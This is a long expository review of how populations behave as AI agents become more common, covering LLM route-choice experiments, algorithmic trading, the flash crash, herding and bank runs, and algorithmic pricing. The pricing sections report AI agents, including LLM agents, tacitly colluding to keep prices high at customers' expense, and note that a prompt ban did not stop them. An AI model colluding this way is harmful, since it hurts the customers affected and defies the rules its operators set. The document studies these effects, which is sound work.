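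More information didn't reliably help. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80. Too many agents now followed the tip, and the crowd began to swing from road to road.

Giving different agents different messages worked better, because it supplied the difference that copies need to take different roles. In groups of 20, the researchers sent the warning to some agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. The average trip took 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 when five did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. Agents that saw only the times chose the emptier road about 70% of the time, and warned agents hardly ever did, so a group with about 30% warned agents split roughly evenly between the roads.

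### Other models and more reasoning

The jam did not occur with every model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents avoid the recommended road more, but it added only about three and five minutes to the average, respectively, and no population locked onto one road by Ezaki and colleagues' definition. The effect was smaller partly because these agents already tended to avoid the road named in the plain tip.

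Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered reduced the harm. In a later set of runs, the average with the warning was 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 with a little and 74.7 with a moderate amount. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse with reasoning. Without it, the model averaged 78 minutes with the warning and never locked onto one road. At its default setting, which includes reasoning, it locked onto one road in all ten runs and averaged 92 minutes with the plain tip and 90 with the warning.

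In one of these runs with the plain tip, 88% of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. Luna seems to have considered the warning without being given it, though a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it reached a decision. Thinking about what others will do helps an agent only if the others don't all reach the same conclusion. A developer who tests one agent at a time would see sensible answers and miss the traffic jam that the agents cause together.

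### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online to play a 40-day version in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Both averages were about what the groups would have achieved by tossing coins. Groups of 20 GPT agents given the same messages averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

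People as a whole followed the tip on about half the days, but some usually followed it and others usually avoided it. Among those who saw the warning, 11 of 120 people followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 98 of 100 agents. The variety among people probably kept their groups balanced, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

It also complicates the advice to mimic people. If an agent works out what a typical commuter would do and does it, every copy may settle on the same road. To match what people achieve together, the agents would have to vary their choices as people do, for example by each tossing a coin. Fifty coin-tossing agents would average 60.8 minutes, less than the agents managed with any of the four messages, and no single agent could expect to gain by doing something else. This works at any AI share as long as the human drivers are evenly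 split too. An operator that controls all the agents could assign half of them to each road.

### Sharing the road with identical agents

Finally, Ezaki and colleagues mixed people and GPT agents in 24 groups of 20, eight at each of three AI shares. Everyone saw the tip and the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which. The table also includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

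| Agents among 20 seats | p | People taking the recommended road | People, minutes | Agents, minutes | Group average, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 51% | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 83% | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 91% | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | 1 | – | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents almost never took the recommended road, whatever the AI share, but people took it more and more often. In groups with 15 agents, the proportion of people taking it rose from 62% in the first few days to 95% in the last ten. People apparently needed only their experience of slow and fast days to make this change, since most had little idea how many agents there were. When agents made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the group, people's average estimates were 63%, 67% and 69%.

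Up to p = 0.5, people could make up for the agents' behavior completely, because ten people on one road balance ten agents on the other. Above that share, there were too few people to do this. If 15 agents all take one road and five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes, the people need 40 and the average is 70. The groups came very close to these figures, so people could have done little more to compensate. At p = 0.5, the agents were already taking about nine minutes longer than the people, which the group average of 62 minutes does not show.

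In both this experiment and the public-spirited fleet example, people who choose their own routes get the faster road once agents are a large majority. The fleet lowers the average travel time by taking the slower road, while the identical agents raise it without benefiting anyone they serve. With 15 agents, a client would save 36 minutes if their agent alone switched roads. If the game's travel times were real, people who delegated their route to an agent would have longer journeys, and those who didn't would have shorter ones as a result.

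Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast between people and agents. The agents were prompted to think about how others would react, but the human participants were not. People could also earn a bonus of up to £2 for short journeys. The mixed groups used only GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, which was especially prone to jams, and every agent in a group ran the same model. Commuters' agents would probably come from several companies, and Ezaki and colleagues didn't test whether a mixture of models would spread out by itself. The roads were identical and the feedback was immediate, which is rarely true of a real commute.

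The evidence that imbalance increases with the AI share is stronger, though the formal statistics are weaker than they look. In the main test, the probability that chance alone would produce such a pattern is 1 in 256, but the test treats eight sets of groups as independent. Some of those sets shared recruitment periods. Groups that needed more people also filled first, and the researchers had seen early results before they completed the last groups. When they combined the sets that shared recruitment periods, too few units remained for any result to be statistically significant. Still, every group with 15 agents was less balanced than every group with five or ten. This is almost inevitable when the agents all choose alike, because they fill more of the seats.

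## Trading algorithms as their share of the market grows

Traders who all act on the same idea move the price against one another, much as drivers who all choose the same road slow one another down. A trading strategy can therefore also be a congestion game, with profit in place of journey time. The effect depends on how much money follows the strategy, regardless of whether people or programs manage it. The AI share p matters mainly because programs may pick the same strategies and act on them at the same moment.

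### A profit that shrinks as others chase it

Suppose a share trades at $100 and a public clue shows that it will be worth $101 tomorrow. For every 10,000 shares that traders buy because of the clue, the price rises by one cent, and all the buyers pay the final price. Someone who buys 1,000 shares can take the price as given and makes almost a dollar on each, but someone who buys 800,000 can't, because the purchase itself raises the price to $100.80. The table shows what happens when each trader buys the most profitable number of shares, given what the others buy.

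| Traders | Shares each buys | Price | Profit per share | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | $100.50 | 50 cents | $250,000 |
| 10 | 90,909 | $100.91 | 9 cents | $8,264 |
| 100 | 9,901 | $100.99 | 1 cent | $98 |

With n traders, each buys 1,000,000/(n + 1) shares. Their combined profit falls from $250,000 with one trader to less than $10,000 with 100. Ten traders could keep the whole $250,000 if each bought only 50,000 shares, but that would be collusion. Collusion is also a worry when sellers use algorithms to set prices.

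Everyone else benefits from the competition, because the price gets close to $101 a day early. This benefit depends on each trader buying less as others arrive. If ten copies of one program each bought 500,000 shares, as a lone trader would, they would push the price to $105 and each lose $2 million. The price would then be further from $101 than it was before anyone noticed the clue.

### Strategies as species

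Farmer's *Market force, ecology and evolution* compares trading strategies to species that feed on one another's mistakes. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) develops the idea in a simulated market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below their estimate. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders buy and sell mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap. The wealth behind each strategy grows or shrinks with its profits.

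The three strategies earn the same return, 2.05% a year, when noise traders hold about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Scholl and colleagues estimated how a small change in one strategy's share near this point affects the returns of all three. The table gives their estimates in percentage points of return for each extra percentage point of wealth.

| Change in the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
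|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

As each strategy grows, its own return falls and the returns of the other two rise. Trend following is the most sensitive to crowding. If its return kept falling at the same rate, gaining another ten percentage points of wealth would eliminate nearly all of it. These effects depend on the mix of strategies. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, the growth of trend followers lowers value investors' returns instead of raising them.

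In one 200-year simulation, the mix of the three wealth shares also explained 79% of the variation in volatility, meaning how much prices jump around. Volatility rose with the wealth of trend followers and fell with the wealth of value investors. The worst bursts came when trend followers were rich and value investors had just lost a lot of money. The model doesn't distinguish between human and AI traders, so a higher p would matter there only if it changed the mix, for example because AI agents preferred to follow trends.

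A trader can't easily tell from its own results that a strategy has become crowded. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Detecting a difference of d between two yearly Sharpe ratios with reasonable confidence takes about (2/d)² years. A difference of 0.1, which would be a 20% improvement on holding the US stock market, would take about 400 years to detect. High-frequency traders can find out sooner because their profits are much steadier, and a difference of 2 takes only about a year to detect.

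### Human and computer trades in currencies

Researchers can seldom see who made each trade in a real market. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) uses records from EBS, the platform where banks did most of their trading between euros, dollars and yen, which labeled each order as human or computer. The records run from 2003, when computer trading there was just starting, to 2007. The trading programs followed built-in rules and long predated language models.

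By the end of 2007, computers were on at least one side of nearly 60% of the trading volume in euro-dollar and dollar-yen, and about 80% in euro-yen. These figures overstate computers' share of the market, because many of the trades had a person on the other side. In euro-dollar and dollar-yen, computers traded with each other in only 10% to 15% of the volume, so they did a little over a third of the buying and selling.

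To find out whether the programs acted alike, Chaboud and colleagues used the fact that two traders who both want to buy can't trade with each other. In every trade, a "maker" has posted a price and a "taker" accepts it. Suppose computers are 30% of the makers and 30% of the takers. If the two sides meet at random, 49% of trades are between humans, 9% are between computers, and 21% have a human maker and a computer taker, with another 21% the other way round. The test ratio is

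R = (21 × 21)/(49 × 9) = 1,

and it equals 1 for any mix of makers and takers as long as they meet at random. If the programs tend to want the same side, they trade with each other less and R rises above 1. In the 2012 draft of *Rise of the Machines*, R was above 1 on more than 95% of days for all three currency pairs, so the programs' strategies were less varied than people's.

This similarity seems to have helped keep exchange rates consistent with one another. Someone who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars should end up with roughly the original sum. When the three rates are briefly out of line, the round trip can make a profit. In 2003 and 2004, a profit of at least 0.01% was available about 0.5% of the time. By 2007, that share had fallen to 0.03% of the time. Using statistical analysis, Chaboud and colleagues attributed at least part of the fall to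 computers, and they found fewer such opportunities when the programs were acting more alike. If many programs spot the same error, their trades quickly remove it, and then none of them has a reason to keep trading.

The results on volatility are less certain. A simple regression linked more computer trading to higher volatility, but computers may trade more because a market is volatile. To separate the two, the 2009 version of *Rise of the Machines* used the fraction of trading floors equipped for computer trading, which changes too slowly to be affected by one volatile day. With this method, more computer trading was linked to lower volatility. A typical monthly rise of 1.5 percentage points in computer participation in euro-dollar trading would lower yearly volatility from about 6.82% to 6.72%, though most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Computers also posted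 a slightly smaller share of prices at the moment of the monthly US jobs report and a larger share over the following hour.

Averages can hide what happens on a bad day. On August 16, 2007, the most volatile day in the data, the yen jumped twice against the dollar. Both times, computers as a group aggressively sold dollars, mostly to people, while the buy and sell orders that people initiated nearly canceled out. People then bought dollars, which partly reversed the move. As in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment, human variety offset some of what the machines did together, and a higher p would presumably have left less of that variety. But crowded trades can also unwind without computers. The yen rose about 7% in one day in October 1998, before EBS allowed computer trading.

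### Quick prices and less research

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) found that when algorithmic trading in US stocks was one standard deviation higher, share prices contained 9% to 13% less of the information in companies' upcoming scheduled announcements. The opposite might be expected if computers remove pricing errors faster. The gap appeared as early as a month before the announcement. The study used 54,879 observations, each covering one stock for one quarter.

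The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. The three exchange rates are public, so correcting them requires only speed. Finding out that a company is selling fewer shoes than expected takes research, such as visiting its shops, and people will do that research only if it is profitable. When a fund starts to trade on what it has found, fast programs can infer the finding from its orders and move the price before the fund has finished trading. As in the example, the researcher pays for the clue and then has to share the profit with a hundred others. Stanford's business school describes a study in which automated traders drove out this kind of research in small-company stocks.

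A rising share of fast traders may first improve prices and later leave less information for prices to reflect. Neither Chaboud and colleagues nor Weller identified a threshold where the second effect outweighs the first. The threshold probably differs between markets, since currencies respond largely to public news, while very few people may know a small company's prospects.

### Reasonable rules and the flash crash

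On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, for about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This is a sensible way to avoid swamping a quiet market, provided that high volume means many willing buyers.

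High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts. Their programs hold few contracts at a time, so they soon sold them, often to one another. According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the volume, in 14 seconds near the bottom of the fall, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

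The two rules work badly together. If outside investors trade 100,000 contracts in a minute, the selling program's target for the next minute is 9,000. If fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 200,000, the target rises to 18,000, although no new buyer has arrived. By 2:45 p.m., waiting buy orders had dropped below 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual stocks kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

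The main dispute is over how much blame the fast traders and the large seller each deserve. The official report, as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, warned that selling programs and trading algorithms together "can quickly erode liquidity", meaning the ability to trade without moving the price much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their behavior when prices fell, though slower market makers did. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sell order for 75,000, more than ten times as many. With an order that large, the fast traders' normal behavior was enough to add to the trouble. Part of the official account rests on an early version of this research, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in evidence.

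Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, when the E-mini falls below the price of the underlying stocks, traders buy the E-mini and sell the stocks, which spreads the selling pressure across both markets. They found suggestive evidence that this stopped working, leaving the seller to depend on buyers in one market. Sources also disagree about what kind of orders the seller placed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data firm Nanex thought the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were of that kind. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner of one of the two regulators, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Markets had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe.

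### Do language models follow the herd?

Traders herd when they disregard their own information and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an earlier herding experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with 32 AI agents. It averaged the results of four now-outdated models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

In a trading experiment, an asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the earlier trades and the current price, and said what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The signals were right 70% of the time. In the first version, the price always reflected the earlier trades correctly, so copying them was never profitable. The AI agents followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals.

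In the second version, the market maker who set the price didn't know whether there had been any news, so the price reacted too slowly to earlier trades and copying could be profitable. The table gives Hansen and Lee's results for this version as percentages of decisions. The last column is for AI agents that also received guidance on how to maximize profit.

| Decision | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents with guidance |
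|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51 | 97 | 19 |
| Traded the same way on either signal | 12 | 0 | 59 |
| Of which, copied the market | 6 | 0 | 47 |

Without guidance, the AI agents never herded, even in the 37% of decisions where herding would have been profitable. In one case, buyers had outnumbered sellers four to one and the price had reached 62. A trader with a bad signal should still have valued the asset at 83 and bought it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, valued it at 30 and chose to sell. With guidance, the agents' average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. The lack of herding was partly a mistake, and a firm that deployed such agents would have good reason to correct it.

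Liu, an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, also questioned what an AI agent's private signal would be outside the laboratory, since nearly all the information available to it is public. Suppose ten agents each have an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. All ten are wrong about once in 169,000 cases. If they all read the same news report and draw the same conclusion from it, they are all wrong in 30% of cases, even though none of them copied another. In *AI in Information Cascades*, Wang (2026) models analysts' recommendations and finds that runs of identical recommendations become more likely as a larger share of analysts rely on the same AI signal.

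Color also influenced the agents, as it does people. When Hansen and Lee labeled good signals green and bad ones red, the agents followed their signals in 99% of decisions. With the colors swapped, the agents followed their signals in 51% of decisions, and in 25% they bought on bad news and sold on good. Such a bias could lead many agents to trade in the same direction even if their information differed.

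Hansen and Lee tested the AI agents separately from people, so their results don't show what a mixed group would do. They acknowledge that people and AI agents trading together could dampen or amplify price movements.

### Runs on a fund

Withdrawing money from a fund can be a coordination game. If many investors withdraw early, the fund may have to sell assets cheaply, which leaves less for those who stay. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank, tests two kinds of AI investor in this situation. One kind used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after every result, and the other used language models that reasoned about the rules.

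The Q-learners and the language models both withdrew when the fund was very weak and stayed when it was very strong. In between, each agent did best by doing what the others did. The Q-learners settled on a sharp cutoff and made the same choice as one another. The language models split because identically prompted agents formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Their choices became more consistent when they received slightly different private signals about the fund.

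Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default without changing the average return. This hardly affected the language models, but the Q-learners began withdrawing even from strong funds. A Q-learner that has lost money by staying tends to avoid staying again, so it rarely learns that staying usually pays. When all the investors learn this way, a few unlucky losses can cause a run on a sound fund.

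The language models split, whereas nearly all of Ezaki and colleagues' commuters made the same choice. One can't assume that copies of a model will act alike, or that they won't. *Machine Spirits* (2026) likewise found that markets with language-model traders can behave in many ways, which makes it hard to predict whether a price bubble will form.

Central banks have so far worried more about AI systems behaving alike. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund have all identified this convergence as an emerging risk to the financial system. The paper argues that AI can improve prices and reduce costs if the systems differ enough, adoption is moderate or the feedback between their trades and prices is weak. These conditions could be hard to maintain if AI's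 share of the market keeps rising and most firms license the same few models.

### What a trading agent should change

An agent should trade in smaller amounts as more money follows its strategy. In the example with the clue, the best order falls from 500,000 shares to 90,909 when nine rivals appear. An agent usually can't count its rivals, though Scholl and colleagues suggest that regulators, who may have access to traders' balance sheets, could track the mix of strategies. But the agent can watch the price. If the ten copies had refused to pay more than $101, they would have broken even instead of losing $2 million each. A trend follower can't protect itself this way because its rule doesn't estimate what the share is worth, so it needs a fixed cap on its position, well below the size that would be best if it were alone.

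Agents also need different information, and licensing different models won't provide it if they all read the same news. Independent research costs money, and Weller's results suggest it is less profitable when fast programs can learn from the researcher's orders. Even different information may not be enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents built on different models can still herd if they interact in a shared environment. It proposes splitting them into groups that face separate environments, or designing their rules so that they don't defer to one another more under stress.

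In a stressed market, a selling program should slow down when the price drops sharply and shouldn't treat high volume as proof that there are buyers. Stopping altogether is harder to get right. Many firms have their own automatic pauses, according to the official report on the 2010 flash crash. This is prudent for a single firm, but if every buyer's program pauses after the same loss, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to. The five-second halt during the crash stopped both sides at once and gave buyers time to return, which no agent could have arranged alone.

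## Pricing algorithms: one adopter against a market of adopters

The ten traders who shared a clue could have kept the whole profit if each had bought less. Sellers can also protect their profits by competing less. Two petrol stations on the same street may each want to cut prices to win the other's customers, but both earn more if neither does. Economists use the term "tacit collusion" for sellers keeping prices high without any agreement, because each expects rivals to retaliate if it cuts prices. Software that monitors a rival's prices all day and responds within minutes might make this easier, at customers' expense.

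### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to report every price change in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the reports for 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations don't announce that they have bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and more than half of the shifts came in the spring or summer of 2017.

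The most informative results come from postcodes with only two stations, where the local AI share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With no adopters, the average margin over wholesale prices and taxes was 8.4 cents a liter. The table shows how adoption changed this margin, in cents per liter.

| Time since adoption | One station adopted | Both adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| 7 to 12 months | +0.1 | +1.2 |
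| Over 12 months | −0.1 | +3.9 |

Over the whole period, adoption by both stations raised the margin by 3.2 cents, or 38%, while adoption by one had no clear effect. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarizes the final version of the study, which used four signs of adoption and found fewer adopters, about 20%. Margins were still almost 40% higher in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted than where none had.

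Once both stations had adopted, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own within five minutes also rose by 18 percentage points. Price increases drew no such response. Before adoption, the more expensive station had undercut the cheaper one on about 10% of days; afterward, it almost never did. A discount that lasts five minutes wins hardly any customers, so neither station has much reason to offer one, even though matching every discount looks like keen competition to drivers.

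Anyone watching a single adopter would have found nothing to worry about, even after a year. If stations adopt at random, both stations have the software in only 4% of pairs when the national share of adopters, p, is 0.2, but in 64% when p is 0.8.

### How firm the German evidence is

The main estimate of 3.2 cents rests on few markets, because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes ended up with two adopters. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5.5 cents.

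Some of those adopters may also be mislabeled, because a manager who changes prices more often in response to a rival's new software could look like an adopter. This mistake is most likely in the about 30 of the 100 markets where both stations changed how they priced in the same month. Assad and colleagues got much the same results without those markets.

A harder problem is that stations choose whether to adopt. Adopters were in denser areas with more competitors, and a simple comparison of margins found a negligible effect. The increase appeared only when the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. This method assumes that the brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software, so it would mislead if brands changed their general pricing policy at the same time.

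Better demand forecasts could raise margins without collusion. But they should also help stations with no local competitor, where average margins didn't change significantly. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* offers another explanation, in which simple programs that react to rivals' prices raise prices even though every seller is competing. In that model, prices should be highest when one seller has much faster technology than the other. The German stations showed no increase in that case, although the model may fit some online shops.

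Nobody outside the companies knows which programs the stations ran. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If both stations on a street use the same supplier, the result may be closer to one company setting both prices than to two programs learning not to undercut each other.

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had better data on Swedish stations, including which program each one used and when. Average margins were somewhat lower at stations with AI pricing, though prices there were relatively high during the afternoon peak. But only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, so this is evidence about rare adopters, and the German study found no increase in margins for them either.

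### How programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in simulations how this could happen without anyone intending it. They used Q-learners, like some of the investors in the fund experiment. Each program has a separate score for every price it could charge after every combination of recent prices. It tries prices at random at first, and after each period it updates one score:

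new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (profit + δ · best score available next).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The last term makes collusion possible because a price cut that earns a good profit today still gets a low score if it leads to a situation in which the rival charges little and profits are poor.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) simulates a market in which sixty customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller, as long as it costs no more than 4. Production is free, prices are whole numbers, and the competitive price is 1. The most successful programs learned this rule: charge 4 if everybody charged 4 last round or everybody charged 1, and otherwise charge 1. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. If one cuts its price to 3, it gets all the customers and earns 180, but in the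 next round both charge 1 and earn 30 each. The seller that cut its price therefore earns 210 over two rounds, when it would have earned 240 by staying at 4. With three sellers, the same cut earns 200 over two rounds instead of 160, so the rule no longer deters it.

Calvano and colleagues' programs also punished price cuts, and then returned gradually to high prices. They usually settled somewhat below the price a monopolist would choose but well above the competitive one. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, though it remained substantial with three or four. To measure it, the researchers compared average profit with two benchmarks:

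Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A score of 0 means full competition, and a score of 1 means the sellers profit as much as a monopoly would. High profits alone don't prove collusion. In earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory, which couldn't punish rivals, held back their output even more than programs with memory. The programs without memory had presumably failed to learn how to compete, and a business would soon replace such a program with a better one.

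One objection to these simulations is that the programs learn slowly. They needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which could mean years of real trading, although prices began to rise much earlier. The year's delay in Germany fits slow learning. A firm could avoid this delay by training its program in a simulated market first, but the program may then learn strategies that work only against its training partner. Among the best three-seller programs in Werner's simulations, 53% had learned longer punishments than those of the simple rule, and 81% of those programs followed a pattern that appeared only once. Two such programs might fail to coordinate with each other, like the two DORAs in Diplomacy.

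### People and programs in the same market

Werner then let people compete with the programs. The 313 participants knew which sellers were algorithms, and the programs no longer learned.

| Sellers | Algorithms among them | p | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.26 |

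With two sellers, the pattern matches the German one. A single program makes no significant difference, but two together push the price almost to the maximum. With three sellers, one program seems to lower the price, although chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The program returns to 4 only after all three sellers have charged 4 or all three have charged 1, and the two people seldom coordinated their prices. The first of three firms to adopt may therefore be worse off, which would slow the spread of such software in larger markets.

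Many people learned how to respond to the program. Facing one in a two-seller market, an estimated 61% kept charging 4, and 29% waited for it to return to 4 and then undercut it. Inexperience also explains some of the difference between people and programs. In all-human markets with three sellers, the average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, when it was no lower than in all-algorithm markets. People who set prices for a living are experienced, so a pricing agent that mimicked them wouldn't necessarily be good for customers. In two-seller markets, though, the programs' prices stayed well above those of even practiced humans.

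The effect of a single program depends on its strategy. In *Human-algorithm interaction*, Normann and Sternberg put one algorithm into markets with two people. The algorithm played a version of tit-for-tat, copying what its rivals had done. Prices rose significantly, but the firm with the algorithm earned less than its rivals. Telling people about the algorithm made no difference, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma experiment with bots.

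### Language models as price setters

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on the language model GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, though they did not communicate and their instructions did not mention coordination. In their written plans, the agents expressed concern about price wars. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices rose.

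Both firms there ran the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four firms run by small, cheap models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Each kind of market ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time, and the table shows averages for the last 50 periods. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models running the four firms | Δ | Average price |
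|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Having a variety of models helped commuter traffic in theory, but it doesn't reliably protect customers from collusion. Markets with a mix of models were not, as a whole, significantly less collusive than markets with only one. The market with one model of each kind came closest to competition, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

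The GPT markets were the worst for everyone. Prices rose so far above the monopoly level that many customers left, and the firms earned less than they would have by competing. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini agent happened to start. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, although each firm earned less than half the competitive profit.

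Whether the high prices in the other markets count as collusion is debatable. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini answered a new price cut with one of their own only about a fifth of the time. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so a cleverer competitor could probably end the high prices. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek agents did roughly this, pricing slightly below the others and earning the most. Gemini pulled prices up and earned less than either DeepSeek or Claude.

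### The customers' side of the account

Lee's figures also show how far the sellers' best outcome is from the public's. If all four firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their combined profit per period rises by 0.48, while the customers' benefit from trading falls by 0.66. Customers lose more than the sellers gain because the share who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%.

Unlike a public-spirited fleet operator, pricing agents work only for sellers. Customers are worse off as the agents coordinate better and as fewer sellers remain outside the arrangement. Giving customers AI shopping agents may not solve this. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of such agents.

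### What competition law covers

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between rivals, and programs that learn to keep prices high have made no such agreement. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm that adopts such software on its own breaks no competition statute in most jurisdictions, and Lee wrote in October 2026 that the law still generally requires an agreement. A British government panel wrote in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if there were more evidence of algorithms coordinating by themselves. Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested in 2018 that, if such evidence appeared, firms might have to prove that their algorithm hadn't contributed to an infringement, and the law might also cover the software's developers. In August 2025, Marty and Warin submitted a note, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, to the Canadian Competition Bureau's consultation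 on algorithmic pricing.

Existing law is easier to apply to competitors who share a supplier, since the supplier can act as the hub of a cartel. In 2022 and 2023, US plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits on this basis against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and a similar one against hotel operators in Las Vegas. Defenders of such software argue that it also has benefits. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites some evidence that it makes rents follow market conditions more closely, which can lower them in a downturn.

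Clark and Ershov discuss banning particular pricing rules, which is possible because a program's rules, unlike a manager's, are in its code. Authorities could also test a program in a simulated market before a firm uses it, and flag it if it punishes price cuts. It would be hard to decide which rules to ban or flag, because matching a rival's lower price is ordinary competition but also made price cuts pointless in Germany. A test would have to run for many rounds, against copies of the same program as well as against people, because the program may look harmless when all the other sellers are human.

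Telling the agents not to collude is probably not enough to stop them. *Institutional AI* tested pairs of language-model firms that chose how much to sell. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Pairs running models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

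## How people change their behaviour around AI agents

The programs in Werner's pricing experiment had stopped learning, but the people who faced them kept adjusting to the programs' behaviour. People are likely to adjust to any agent with a fixed policy. They may copy the agent, leave work to it or take advantage of it, and its effect on a population depends on which they do.

### Copying an agent that always helps

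In the prisoner's dilemma model by Booker and colleagues, people can copy AI agents as well as one another. Two players who cooperate earn R each, and a player who exploits a cooperator earns T, which is more. From time to time a person picks a random member of the population, human or AI, and copies that member's choice with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other member earns. The selection strength β sets how much payoffs matter. At zero, people toss a coin, and at high values they copy only those who do better. The AI agents never change.

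"Samaritan" agents cooperate with everyone, while "Discriminatory" agents cooperate only with people who cooperate. Only Discriminatory agents can make helping more rewarding than not helping, once p passes the earlier threshold of c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. Samaritan agents can still bring everyone to cooperate, because people can always copy them.

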